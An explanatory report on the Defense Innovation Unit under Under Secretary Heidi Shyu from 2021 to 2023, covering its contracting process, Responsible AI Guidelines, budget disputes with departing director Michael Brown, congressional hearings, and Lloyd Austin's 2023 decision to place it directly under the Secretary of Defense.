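# Heidi Shyu's oversight of the Defense Innovation Unit and its 2023 reorganization

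## What the Defense Innovation Unit does and where it stood in 2021

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology, including artificial intelligence and drones, into the US military. It is based in Mountain View, in California's Silicon Valley, and its staff includes civilians, active-duty troops and reservists. DIU looks for companies that already have technology close to what a part of the military needs, pays them to turn it into a prototype, and tries to get the prototypes that work into service.

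From July 2021, DIU reported to Heidi Shyu, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In April 2023, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin moved it out of her office and had its director report to him. Michael Brown, who ran DIU until September 2022, had already complained publicly about its budget and support. Later reorganizations returned part of DIU's supervision to the Research and Engineering office, and the argument over where DIU belongs has continued since the people who started it left.

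### Why the Pentagon set it up, and who was in charge of it

The Pentagon has long bought most of its technology from a fairly small group of defense contractors that have organized themselves around its procurement rules. A startup with a good image-recognition program or a cheap drone usually has other customers and little reason to spend years learning those rules. By the mid-2010s, such companies were producing much of the best work in software, AI and small drones. Secretary of Defense Ash Carter announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, in April 2015. *DIUx 2.0* (2016), an article carried by DSIAC, a Pentagon technical information center, described DIUx as a bridge between the procurement bureaucracy and Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs.

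Raj Shah, an entrepreneur and Air National Guard F-16 pilot whom Carter put in charge of the unit in May 2016, used his own experience to explain why the military needed it. Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016) recounts that he had flown at night near the border between Iraq and Iran in a jet whose GPS could not show him a moving map with the border on it, though private pilots in Cessnas had such a map on an iPad. Shah said that adding it to the F-16 would have cost many millions of dollars and taken years.

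At the same event, on May 11, 2016, Carter announced, "DIUx will report directly to me." He said he could not let everybody do that, but was making the change because he considered the unit's mission important and wanted decisions made quickly. He also said he had requested $30 million for contracts with nontraditional companies. He called this a starting point because he expected the military services to add their own money, and the unit has depended on funding from other organizations from the beginning.

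The Department of Defense's *DIUx Fact Sheet* lists the direct line to the Secretary among the improvements of May 2016, so DIUx cannot have had it in its first year, although a 2018 news report carried by SDQuebec says the unit answered to the Secretary from its creation. DIUx kept the direct line for about 21 months. On February 1, 2018, on orders from Congress, the Pentagon split its office for acquisition and technology into R&E, whose head is the department's chief technology officer, and the Acquisition and Sustainment office, which oversees buying and maintaining weapons. DIUx moved under R&E that month, according to the SDQuebec report, and Shah left at about the same time.

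The department still intended to keep the unit after it lost its direct line. On August 3, 2018, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped "experimental" from its name, and in the Department of Defense's *Redesignation of the Defense Innovation Unit* (2018) he said the change reflected DIU's permanence. Brown, a former chief executive of the software company Symantec, took over that September.

Austin's decision in 2023 restored Carter's arrangement. When Shyu arrived, her predecessors at R&E had already supervised DIU for more than three years.

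The unit's charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)* (2016), which officials amended in November 2018, gave the under secretary close supervision of DIU on paper. The under secretary appointed DIU's head, had to agree to the other partners in its leadership, chaired the group that reviewed its proposed projects, and held regular calls to go over its hiring and contracts. If a Pentagon rule stood in the way of a project, DIU could ask for a waiver. The official responsible for the rule had ten business days to answer, and the under secretary could review a refusal. An under secretary who cared about DIU could therefore speed up its work, but neglect could slow it down even if nothing was cancelled.

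Besides DIU, Shyu oversaw the Missile Defense Agency, the department's laboratories and engineering centers, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Heidi Shyu*. She was responsible for research, development and prototyping across the whole department. By March 2023 she was also running a series of joint experiments with the services' prototypes and starting an Office of Strategic Capital to help suppliers find financing, according to her testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense* (2024), the record of a subcommittee hearing. She had worked for years in the defense industry, including at Raytheon, and then as the Army's top acquisition official under President Obama, so her career had been inside the traditional system that Carter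 wanted DIU to find a way around.

### How a DIU project runs

A project starts when a military user, such as an Army unit, a combatant command or a defense agency, has a problem. DIU can seek out such users, and under the charter the services' vice chiefs tell it what they most need, but it cannot invent the need itself. Jared Dunnmon, then DIU's technical director for AI, described the next steps in an interview with Federal News Network. DIU publishes a short description of the problem through what it calls a commercial solutions opening. Traditional contractors and newcomers both submit bids. DIU narrows the field and gets the winners on contract within months.

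This stage is fast because DIU uses other transaction agreements. These fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms that a commercial firm will recognize. However, the Department of Defense charter let DIU use contracting powers only through a military department or another agency, and only with the under secretary's approval. Some of the contracting staff came from the services and from Acquisition and Sustainment.

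The prototype phase lasts one to two years. DIU manages it, and the military partner sets the criteria for success. If the prototype meets them, federal law (10 U.S.C. § 4022) lets the government give the same company a production contract without a new competition, as long as companies competed for the prototype. This is the method's main advantage. But the military partner is not required to buy the product, and it must fund production from its own budget. A service that likes a prototype but has no budget line for it usually does not go on to production.

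William LaPlante, who headed Acquisition and Sustainment, compared the difficulty to building a house when he spoke to the subcommittee. The family has to agree on the house, have the money in the right year and find a builder who is ready. The Pentagon equivalents are the requirement (an approved statement of what the military needs), the budget and the contract. LaPlante said that, with some exceptions, the three do not come together below the level of the Deputy Secretary. DIU can supply a contractor, but it has no power over the requirement or the budget, and for the most part neither did Shyu. This is why so many prototypes end in the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a funded production contract.

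Representative Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the hearing with a chart tracing the acquisition of one commercial device. In 2007, during the Iraq War, troops received small numbers of the device, which successfully protected them against roadside bombs. The services then took six years to write a requirement for it and five more to get it through planning and budgeting. DIU spent two years on the prototype. Contracting took another three years under the standard federal rules, although the faster route to production was available. Troops began to receive the finished product in late 2022 and early 2023.

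DIU accounted for only two of those 16 years, so soldiers would still have waited 14 if it had delivered the prototype overnight. LaPlante, who said he did not know the case, drew much the same lesson from the chart as members of the House Armed Services Committee. "The DIU did its job," he told Gallagher. He said the years spent on the requirement meant that the department could not decide whether it wanted the product. The last three years had a different cause, which was easier to fix. LaPlante wanted every prototype contract to contain a hook, a clause that moves a successful company directly into production. He said the Pentagon did not do this nearly enough, partly because Congress appropriates research and production money separately.

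LaPlante thought that DIU and similar offices should ask companies for a production plan along with the research proposal. Shyu answered that her side concentrated on getting a prototype to work, and that asking for production was the next step. The exchange was friendly and the difference small, but the chart on the screen makes it look larger, because that next step took up the last three years.

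Gallagher called his example the norm, one of hundreds or thousands. One chart cannot show that, and the numbers that could have did not exist. When Representative Dale Strong asked how many research and development programs had failed to transition into use in the past five years, Shyu said she did not have the data. She was still deciding what to count as a transition. The usual case was a new weapons program with money to buy in quantity, but she also wanted to include purchases of finished commercial products and software added to systems already in service. LaPlante gave a shorter definition, that the technology "gets to the warfighter."

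By the time of Brown's appointment, DIU had awarded 81 prototype contracts, and military members were using the results of 13 (16 percent), according to DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Gets a New Leader* (2018). This does not mean the rest failed, since the unit was three years old and many projects must still have been running. Some prototypes should fail anyway, and LaPlante suggested to Gallagher that "Valley of Nice Try" was the better name for those nobody ought to buy.

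### AI projects and the Responsible AI Guidelines

By late 2021, DIU had AI projects under way in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). DIU also kept the Blue UAS list of small drones it had vetted for security so that military buyers did not have to.

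One of the better documented AI projects was with Quantifind, a California company whose software searches for financial crime. Quantifind's *The Report Provides a Process for Operationalizing the DoD’s Ethical Principles* (2021) describes a joint effort to help military analysts counter foreign influence operations, using data that anyone can find or buy. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”* reports that larger language models improved performance but could introduce biases and behave irregularly, and that the team needed to test the whole chain of models as well as each one separately. Both accounts come from the vendor, so they are better evidence of what the team learned than of how much the software helped anyone.

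A team building a system to examine x-ray images realized, while working through DIU's questions, that the system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. *Ethics for an Automated Army* reports that the team then tested the model on rare classes of image.

Those questions came from the Responsible AI Guidelines, which DIU published on November 15, 2021. In February 2020, the Pentagon had adopted five principles, stating that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Companies working with DIU wanted to know what these principles required of them. Vergun writes in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that DIU spent about 18 months developing the guidelines with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The 33-page document contained flowcharts, advice and a worksheet for each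 phase of a project. It applied only to DIU's own purchases.

In the planning phase, contractors and officials had to define the task, the measure of success and the baseline, which was how well people did the job without AI. They also had to say where the data came from and why it was relevant, and identify whom the system would affect and how it might harm them. During development, contractors had to explain how they would prevent anyone from manipulating the data, who was responsible for changes in what the system could do, and how others would monitor and audit it. After deployment, they had to keep checking that the data was valid and the system worked as planned, and record any harm.

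DIU also considered it acceptable for a team to drop a system. FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* quotes DIU's statement that some proposed national security systems "may have no route to responsible deployment." Dunnmon told Federal News Network that some people had looked at the cost of maintaining an AI system properly and doubted it was worth it, and he thought they might be right. As VentureBeat noted, DIU wrote nothing about autonomous weapons, the issue that most worried outside critics.

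The guidelines were not law, but a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction. DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the process as a way to reveal and document problems, with no guarantee that they had been solved. Eleven vendors tried it in 2022. Some first sent answers too short to assess. One hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared disclosing its algorithm, until DIU promised confidentiality and clarified that it was not asking for source code. DIU estimated that each worksheet took roughly two to six hours. It also noticed that companies that understood the guidelines well tended to perform better overall, which is plausible, but eleven vendors are too few to support a strong conclusion.

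Oversight was weakest after delivery. The military often lacked both the people and the tools to monitor a deployed AI system and relied on the vendor to do it. DIU found that its military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

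## The dispute over support for DIU under Shyu, 2021 to March 2023

In late April 2022, nine months after Shyu took office, Michael Brown announced that he would leave DIU in September, at the end of his four-year term. He told colleagues that senior leaders had not supported the unit. Within three weeks, members of Congress were raising his complaints with Shyu.

### Brown's complaint and the Pentagon's answer

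In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Outgoing DIU head ‘frustrated… we’re not supported’ more by big Pentagon* (2022), Brown described "benign neglect" by top officials. He said they gave speeches about the importance of commercial technology but paid no attention to DIU's budget because the unit was so small. DIU's funding had fallen by 20 percent from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2022, and it had lost staff positions to other Pentagon offices over several years. Brown also had not met Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks in person for more than a year, although she had recently flown to Silicon Valley to talk to the kind of companies DIU works with.

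Brown did not blame only the current leadership. He said it had been "the same thing" under President Trump, and that Mike Griffin, who ran R&E when Brown joined, had not been very supportive on funding. Griffin declined to comment. Brown also thought the fiscal 2022 budget process had been too disorderly for a small office to win anyone's support. Much of what he complained about had therefore started before Shyu arrived, and he did not criticize her by name in the interview.

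After the interview came out, Pentagon spokesman Eric Pahon sent Breaking Defense a reply saying that Hicks appreciated DIU's role. He said that Brown met regularly with Shyu, and Shyu with Hicks, and that this was normal in any large organization. He added that under Shyu the department was integrating DIU's efforts with its wider work through bodies such as the Innovation Steering Group, which Shyu convened every month with the services and the combatant commands.

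Pahon confirmed that Hicks and Brown did not meet regularly, and he did not answer the points about money and staff. He was right that deputy secretaries do not usually meet with officials at Brown's level. But decisions about buying new technology usually needed someone at Hicks's level, as LaPlante told Congress. If Brown could not reach Hicks, he depended on Shyu to argue DIU's case to her, along with the cases of the other organizations Shyu supervised.

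President Biden nominated Brown to run the Acquisition and Sustainment office, which would have given him much more power over buying than he had at DIU, but Brown withdrew in July 2021 during an inspector general's investigation. Reilly (2022), in *Vaunted Defense Innovation Unit nearing inflection point*, reports that the investigation concerned allegations that he had ignored federal hiring rules and misused contracting authorities at DIU. It was still open in June 2022. Brown said that DIU's own review had found no merit in the allegations.

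Brown did not think DIU had failed. He said that during his term it had moved 43 capabilities into military use, eight of them since October 2021, and that 45 percent of its projects had made the transition. Reilly gives a lower rate of about 37 percent, based on 44 transitions from nearly 120 projects between 2016 and September 2021, and Shyu told Congress the rate was about 40 percent. Brown's figure may leave out projects that were still running. These rates look respectable, but Shyu had no comparable figure for the rest of the department.

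Brown was bothered by how little the department bought from companies DIU had brought in. In an exit interview with C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, he estimated that those companies had won about $4 billion in follow-on contracts, equal to 0.4 percent of the roughly $1 trillion worth of goods the department had bought over the same period. He said DIU had grown from a few dozen projects in 2018 to 100, with the same number of active-duty troops as when Carter set it up. He also needed more government positions, because much of DIU's contracting work is legally reserved for government employees.

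### Two sets of budget figures

Press reports from 2022 give very different sums for DIU's budget, apparently because they count different accounts. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon technology chief pledges support for DIU following director’s departure* reports a cut of $7 million in fiscal 2022, then a $16 million increase in the fiscal 2023 request, to $43.9 million. These figures imply that DIU had about $28 million in 2022 and $35 million in 2021. They fit DIU's main research line in the defense budget, for which the Department of Defense records $34.4 million in 2021. A cut of $7 million from $35 million also matches Brown's figure of 20 percent.

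Reilly reports $103 million for 2021, $79.3 million for 2022 and a request of $89.4 million for 2023. These totals probably include two programs under DIU. National Security Innovation Capital awards $500,000 to $3 million to startups developing early-stage hardware, and the National Security Innovation Network connects the military with universities and startups. Reilly does not list the accounts, but the 2022 amounts for DIU (about $28 million), the capital program ($15 million) and the network ($35 million) add up to about $78 million, close to the reported total. The wider totals fell 23 percent from 2021 to 2022, so both sets of figures support Brown.

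The final figures are more favorable to the department. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2023), the Pentagon's research budget tables, lists actual funding for DIU's main line in fiscal 2022 as $36.5 million, over $8 million more than the disputed figure and slightly more than in 2021. Money was apparently added during the year, though the tables give no reason. Brown still had to plan with the smaller figure in the spring of 2022, and money added late is a poor basis for hiring.

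### The hearing of May 12, 2022

Shyu testified before the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for technology two days after Pahon's reply appeared. The committee published the transcript as *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2023). Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had visited DIU the week before. He asked why it seemed to struggle for support from senior leaders when it gave such a good return on the money. Shyu praised DIU's work and then moved on to the Army's Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office, which also looks for ideas from small companies, and Langevin repeated his question.

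This time she answered that DIU had "very strong support" and said she backed it 100 percent. She had waited for COVID to subside before flying out, and had spent a whole day there the previous month. She thought its staff were a little frustrated by the fiscal 2022 cut, "but that was in the last administration." That was only partly fair, because the Biden administration sent Congress the 2022 budget in May 2021, before Shyu took office but four months after Trump left.

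Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Shyu, "It has been Congress, not the Department, that has repeatedly pushed investment in DIU." He said the fiscal 2023 request was flat compared with 2021, and worth 10 percent less after inflation, and asked how DIU could improve on its success with that. Shyu said she completely agreed, and added that fiscal 2022 had been worse, with a cut of 30 percent.

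Neither of them said which accounts they meant, and their exchange does not closely match either set of published figures. The 2023 request for DIU's main budget line was about a quarter higher than 2021, an increase well above Moulton's allowance for inflation. By Reilly's wider totals, the request was 13 percent lower even before inflation. Shyu's 30 percent is larger than the cut by either measure.

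Moulton was right that Congress was adding the money. In the next appropriation, for fiscal 2023, the department requested $43.9 million for DIU's main line, and Congress provided $69.9 million. *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform* (Thomas, 2023) reports that DIU's funding, including its separate prototyping account and the capital program, rose from $43 million to $112 million in a single year.

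In her defense, Shyu said she took office too late, on July 29, 2021, to influence the fiscal 2023 budget, which "was pretty much baked 2 weeks before I came in." Her first opportunity to influence DIU's funding was fiscal 2024, and she promised a much stronger request.

Her testimony about another program makes this less convincing. Earlier in the hearing she had described the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which began in the second half of 2021 and already had 32 projects in the fiscal 2023 request. By her own account, the budget still had room for something new after mid-July. The Army's share of the projects alone came to more than $100 million, so an extra $10 million or $20 million for DIU would have been a small change by comparison. Still, the experiments may have had stronger backing from her superiors, and an under secretary cannot win every argument in her first months.

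Moulton wanted far more than that. In 2020 he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had led a task force that recommended multiplying the budget of DIU and similar offices by ten. Shyu had not heard of its report. When Moulton asked her whether a tenfold increase was about right, she answered that DIU was not the only organization bringing in commercial technology. Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, told Reilly that "tenfold" seemed more like a sweeping gesture than the result of analysis, and that a much larger DIU might lose its purpose of starting projects and passing them on.

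Reilly wrote that some lawmakers blamed Shyu for the lack of focus on DIU and for not increasing investment in it faster. The members quoted by name mostly criticized the department. Moulton said that "leadership" had not made DIU enough of a priority, and that Brown had spent too much effort just keeping it alive. Langevin thought a lack of money was artificially constraining it. Banks worried about how many technology officials had quit, including the Air Force's first chief software officer, and told the witnesses he hoped they were listening to those people's frustrations. At the hearing, nobody accused Shyu of opposing DIU or of making the 2022 cut. The members had better grounds for criticizing the 2023 request, the first sent to Congress while she was in office.

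### Shyu's diagnosis: no "pull" from the buyers

When Banks asked Shyu what DIU should do next, she said its biggest challenge was getting the services' acquisition offices to take what it had found into production. "It is the pull from the acquisition community that we need," she said. Small companies had produced plenty of prototypes, she told him, but fewer made it through the later stages.

She gave two reasons why the pull was weak. The first was the budget calendar. Secretary Austin had once asked her why he saw so much innovation outside the department and could not get it inside. She replied that an official who sees a good prototype can buy it only if someone put it in the budget plan two years earlier. By the time the money arrives, the product may be obsolete.

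The second was that the Pentagon judges program managers on cost, schedule and performance once a weapon becomes an official program with its own budget. A new component from a startup puts all three at risk. If it fails, Shyu said, it draws heavy criticism from Congress and the press, and the manager's career is over. Early research is different because people expect some of it to fail.

Brown agreed with nearly all of this. He told Breaking Defense that program managers should have incentives to move fast and that the department should give commercial companies more production contracts. In his September interview with C4ISRNET, he added that managers who saved money by using commercial technology should keep some of the savings, since at the time the program lost that part of its budget. Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, told the subcommittee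 that an Air Force study had reached similar conclusions. The study's first recommendation was more money for the transition itself.

They disagreed about what this meant for DIU's budget. If the shortage is of buyers, ten times as much money for prototypes could mean ten times as many prototypes that nobody buys. Brown answered that he had never seen stronger demand from inside the department, and pointed to his 100 projects. Those projects are decent evidence of demand, because each needs a military partner, but sponsoring a prototype costs a service much less than buying a thousand finished products. DIU's record suggests both had a point. Only about two in five projects found a buyer or user, but more projects would probably still have meant more transitions.

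Brown and Shyu also differed over how much of what the military needs is sold commercially. Brown told C4ISRNET that commercial companies led in 11 of the 14 technologies on Shyu's priority list, and that this was a reason to spend more on DIU. In a written answer to the House Armed Services Committee, Shyu said that many of the capabilities the department needed most were unique to warfare and would never be viable commercial products. Both claims can be true, since companies may lead in AI or autonomy without making missiles. But an official who starts from Shyu's view will treat DIU as one useful office among many, which is how she described it throughout the hearing.

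### What she built instead

Shyu backed three programs aimed at the valley of death, all of them outside DIU.

The most direct was a fund called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, or APFIT. Congress gave it $100 million in fiscal 2022 to help small companies that had prototypes the military wanted but could not afford to start production. This was nearly three times what DIU's main budget line received that year. In March 2023 Shyu told the House Armed Services Committee that APFIT was already delivering equipment, including underwater mine detection and munitions that glide to their targets.

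The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, or RDER, was meant to make the services want to buy new technology. Shyu's office took a list of gaps in the military's ability to fight jointly and asked the services for prototypes that might fill them. It received more than 200 proposals within five weeks and chose 32. The office planned to test prototypes in realistic conditions every six months so that commanders could see what worked. A prototype that failed could return six months later with a better design, and LaPlante's office would speed up the purchase of any that succeeded. Congress put $24.8 million into RDER's central account for fiscal 2023, and the department requested $79.8 million for 2024, with more money for projects in the services' own budgets. The experiments were only just starting in March 2023, so there were no results yet.

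The Office of Strategic Capital, which Austin announced in December 2022, was meant to help companies borrow. Shyu first modeled it on an Air Force program that used government money to attract venture investment. For example, $1 million from a small-business research fund and $1 million from the office that wanted the product would attract $2 million from venture investors. By March 2023 she was talking mainly about loan guarantees. She reminded Representative Ro Khanna that the Department of Energy had lent Tesla more than $400 million to expand production, which the company repaid in three years. She also wanted to keep investors from rival countries out of companies that make critical parts.

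The Pentagon did not yet have the legal authority to make such loans. It requested $99 million for the office for fiscal 2024. *FY24 Budget Outlook* (Thomas, 2023) reports that Senate appropriators rejected the request that summer because the department had not sought the authorization it needed, while House appropriators proposed the full amount.

Of the three, APFIT came closest to solving the problem Shyu had described, because it paid for production. A loan can pay for a factory, but the company has to repay it from sales, so it still needs the customer it was missing. RDER could show a service that a product worked, but the service still had to find the money to buy it. Each program was a reasonable response to weak demand, but none gave Brown the staff or budget he was asking for. Someone running DIU in 2022 could easily have concluded that the attention was going elsewhere.

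### The search for a successor and the fiscal 2024 request

Shyu told Banks that she could have extended Brown's term by a year at most. She preferred someone who could serve through the rest of her term and into the next administration, to avoid a lapse during the transition. Brown said one more year was too short to make a difference. Shyu wanted his successor to know both government and the commercial world, ideally including venture capital. Someone who understood acquisition could help the services adopt technology faster, she said, "rather than just being extremely frustrated by the bureaucracy internally." Breaking Defense noted that Brown had come to DIU with little experience of the Pentagon's acquisition system.

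The department opened the search in mid-July, more than two months after Brown's announcement. Edwards (2022) reports that the new director was to report directly to Shyu, so there was no public sign yet that DIU would leave her office. Brown left at the start of September, and his deputy, Mike Madsen, became acting director. Shyu had extended Madsen's term by a year so that he could fill in. DIU still had no permanent director in March 2023. The department had known since April 2022 that it would need one, and the gap of more than six months did nothing to rebut the charge of neglect, although recruiting an executive from industry into government takes time.

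On March 23, 2023, at the hearing where Gallagher showed his chart, Representative Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said DIU had been without a director for a while and asked whether the department was putting more resources into it or "peeling and paring back." Shyu answered that DIU had received a "substantial increase" in the fiscal 2024 budget and that she was "super excited" about the new director. She said the news would come very shortly and that she did not want to get ahead of Secretary Austin.

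Whether the increase was substantial depends on the starting point. These are the sums in the Department of Defense tables, in millions of dollars:

| Account | Fiscal 2022, actual | Fiscal 2023, enacted | Fiscal 2024, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU main research line | 36.5 | 69.9 | 104.7 |
| DIU Prototyping | 15.6 | 41.9 | none |
| National Security Innovation Capital | no separate line | no separate line | 15.1 |
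| National Security Innovation Network | 34.9 | 79.3 | 21.6 |
| Total | 87.0 | 191.1 | 141.4 |

Shyu kept the promise she had made to Moulton. The request for the main line was more than double the previous year's $43.9 million. But Congress had already provided much of that increase, and the department was closing the prototyping account. Across the first three rows, the request was only 7 percent above what DIU already had, and Thomas calls it "steady." With the network included, it was 26 percent lower, mostly because the department did not ask Congress to repeat a $50 million addition for regional centers where startups could meet military buyers.

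The department also forecast that the main line would fall from its new level to $95.2 million in fiscal 2025 and $76.2 million in 2026, then stay at around $75 million through 2028. Slotkin had asked whether DIU was growing or shrinking, and under that plan it would grow and then shrink. Twelve days after the hearing, Austin announced the new director and ended Shyu's oversight of DIU.

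## The April 2023 decision and what it changed

On April 4, 2023, Austin sent the Pentagon's leaders a memo that placed DIU, "effective immediately," under "the authority, direction and control of the Secretary of Defense." In its charter, the Department of Defense had used almost the same words to put DIU under the head of R&E. The same day, the Pentagon announced that Doug Beck, a vice president at Apple, would be DIU's new director.

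### What Austin ordered, and why

Austin connected the decision to the 2022 National Defense Strategy and the threats from China and Russia. According to Washington Technology's *Apple VP appointed to lead Defense Innovation Unit*, he wrote that the department could not meet its goals without the private sector's "innovative power." He said the changes would help DIU carry out its mission of speeding up the adoption of commercial technology. These reasons show why DIU mattered to him but don't explain why it needed to report to someone else.

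In the passages that reporters quoted, Austin did not criticize Shyu or mention Brown's complaints. Reporters added that background themselves; Washington Technology, for example, recalled Brown's phrase "benign neglect." Everstine, in *Austin Picks New Defense Innovation Unit Director*, wrote that Austin wanted to make DIU more visible inside the department. DIU later attributed the decision to urgency because the usual ways of buying weapons would not deliver what the military needed until the 2030s. These reasons are all plausible, but the link between the decision and Brown's departure is an inference.

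Shyu's office lost its authority over DIU but still had to support it. Albon reported for C4ISRNET that Austin told R&E to "use all available resources to support DIU's mission," including human resources and administrative support. DIU therefore still relied on Shyu's office for help with personnel, although a shortage of staff had been one of Brown's main complaints.

Beck was also to be a senior adviser to Austin and Hicks. He had 90 days to assess whether DIU could meet its objectives and to propose a plan with milestones. He had worked at Apple since 2009, was a captain in the Navy Reserve, and had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. He had also founded DIU's reserve unit in 2015 and led it until 2019. His background was close to the mix of government and commercial experience that Shyu had told Congress she wanted.

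Shyu does not appear to have said anything in public about losing DIU. Nine days after the memo, she spoke at an industry event about a new science and technology strategy and the RDER experiments, as Albon (2023) reports in *Pentagon’s Shyu gives ‘sneak peek’ of tech strategy focused on teaming*. The following February she told Congress she was pleased that Beck, whom she called a counterpart, was testifying beside her. Officials make such remarks at hearings regardless of their views, so what she thought of the decision remains unknown.

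### How Congress made it permanent

Another secretary could have cancelled Austin's memo with a new memo. In December 2023, Congress made that harder by writing the arrangement into Section 913 of the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act, which became 10 U.S.C. § 4127. The section took effect 180 days later, in June 2024, so DIU's new position depended only on the memo for more than a year.

Under the U.S. Code section *Defense Innovation Unit*, the director reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority" and can give the Secretary an opinion without first getting any other official's agreement. The director is also a principal staff assistant, a senior official who advises the Secretary directly on an assigned area. The under secretary chose the director under the old charter, but the statute gives that choice to the Secretary, who must pick someone with substantial experience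 in innovation and commercial technology.

Congress also made DIU the department's principal liaison with startups, technology companies and venture investors, and required it to "coordinate and harmonize" what other Pentagon organizations do with commercial technology. DIU can fund projects at the services' innovation offices with its own money and monitor them. But the section does not let the director make a service write a requirement or buy a product.

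The law did not clearly separate DIU's work from Shyu's. Elsewhere in the U.S. Code, the under secretary supervises technology transition, experimentation and "appropriate prototyping activities" across the department. DIU does all of these with commercial products. The overlap was already apparent in 2023, when a House draft proposed changing Shyu's position to under secretary for "technology integration and innovation." DefenseScoop's *Legislators call for reorganizing Pentagon’s R&D office* noted that the draft did not explain how this official would fit with the newly elevated DIU. Shyu kept her old title, and it remained unclear how her role fit with DIU's.

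### DIU 3.0 and the new division of work

Austin approved Beck's plan, which DIU announced in August 2023 as "DIU 3.0." Beck (2024), in *DIU 3.0*, a paper published by a Washington think tank, described two earlier phases, in which DIU first built contacts between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley and then showed that it could quickly turn commercial products into military prototypes. He acknowledged that DIU had taken on projects wherever it could match a willing military customer with a company, and that the services had rarely bought the results in large enough numbers to affect their war plans.

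Beck wanted DIU to concentrate on the military's most serious gaps and leave smaller projects to the services' own innovation offices. He sent DIU staff to work inside the combatant commands. One became deputy director and chief technology officer of a new technology directorate at Indo-Pacific Command, and another advised the group that organizes military aid to Ukraine. DIU would also work only on projects that a service had agreed to expand if the prototype succeeded.

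In *Outpacing China*, his prepared testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Beck (2024) blamed the slow budget process and cautious officials for how little the services bought, as Shyu had in 2022. He called the private sector's view of the Pentagon as a bad customer "largely justified." Although DIU had left Shyu's office, she and Beck both still thought the main problem was with the buyers.

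Beck was better placed to work on it. Shyu had convened the Innovation Steering Group in 2022, but by 2024 the senior forum was the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks led with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Beck set its agenda and chaired its supporting working group. The service secretaries, combatant commanders and senior officials from the Secretary's office took part. Beck did not name Shyu in his list of participants, though an under secretary would normally be one of those senior officials.

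Beck also led the Defense Innovation Community of Entities, which DIU formed in December 2023 to stop the Pentagon's many innovation offices from duplicating one another's work. By October 2024, 32 organizations had taken part, including DARPA, which Shyu's office supervised. Beck, who had nominally been Shyu's subordinate, was now coordinating some of her other subordinates.

Shyu, LaPlante and Beck testified together on February 15, 2024. In *Outpacing China*, Shyu (2024) divided the work by stage. Her office's RDER experiments would take a prototype to a finished product, and Replicator, which she said DIU led, would take finished autonomous systems into large-scale production. LaPlante's office would help with rapid fielding. The offices' work was less neatly divided in practice, because DIU had also spent years turning prototypes into products.

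APFIT, Shyu's fund for small companies starting production, gave the offices a more practical connection. In 2021 DIU had hired a company new to defense work to upgrade the cameras and lasers that track and warn aircraft near Washington. The Air Force gave the company a production contract in early 2023, and that May APFIT added $16.8 million, which Beck said brought the system into use several years sooner. Most of this happened while DIU was still under Shyu, but the APFIT money came a month after it left. Her office and DIU could evidently cooperate under either arrangement, but such cases were uncommon. Shyu credited DIU with identifying two of the 21 projects APFIT had funded by February 2024.

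### The money and the transitions

In the summer of 2023, House appropriators proposed giving DIU more than $1 billion, about ten times its existing budget. They wanted a "hedge portfolio" of cheap drones, satellites and other equipment in case the Pentagon's established weapons had weaknesses or were too few. Thomas traces the idea to proposals that Brown and the Navy's chief of research, Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, made in 2022. Senate appropriators wanted only a small increase. They thought the department already had enough legal authority to buy technology flexibly and worried that spreading it across more offices would weaken the officials who normally do the buying.

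The House got most of what it wanted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published the resulting figures in GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). The table compares them with the administration's request, in millions of dollars:

| Account | Fiscal 2024, requested | Fiscal 2024, available |
|---|---|---|
| DIU main research line | 104.7 | 225.2 |
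| DIU Prototyping | none | 131.9 |
| DIU Fielding | none | 589.4 |
| National Security Innovation Capital | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| National Security Innovation Network | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Total | 141.4 | 983.2 |

The total was almost seven times the request and 431 percent more than DIU and its components had in fiscal 2023. Most of the increase went into the new fielding account, which DIU could use for development, testing or procurement, avoiding the usual split between research and production money. The account also had to support the combatant commands and other innovation offices.

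DIU put $15 million of its flexible funding into small drones for Army companies. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, testimony from May 2025 (misdated 2024 on its cover), Beck said the project went from idea to first fielding in six months, compared with two to five years for another of the Pentagon's fast methods. The comparison favors DIU because the Army had already approved its requirement in June 2023, a step that took six years in Gallagher's example.

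Hiring was harder to fix. In February 2024, Beck called talent DIU's most pressing challenge. He needed people who knew both the technology industry and the military, but they often could not wait for a slow government job offer that came with a large pay cut. Congress ordered the Secretary to review whether DIU had enough staff for its new duties. DIU officials told GAO that they did not have enough staff to support the innovation community they led. Congress expanded DIU's hiring powers in the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act.

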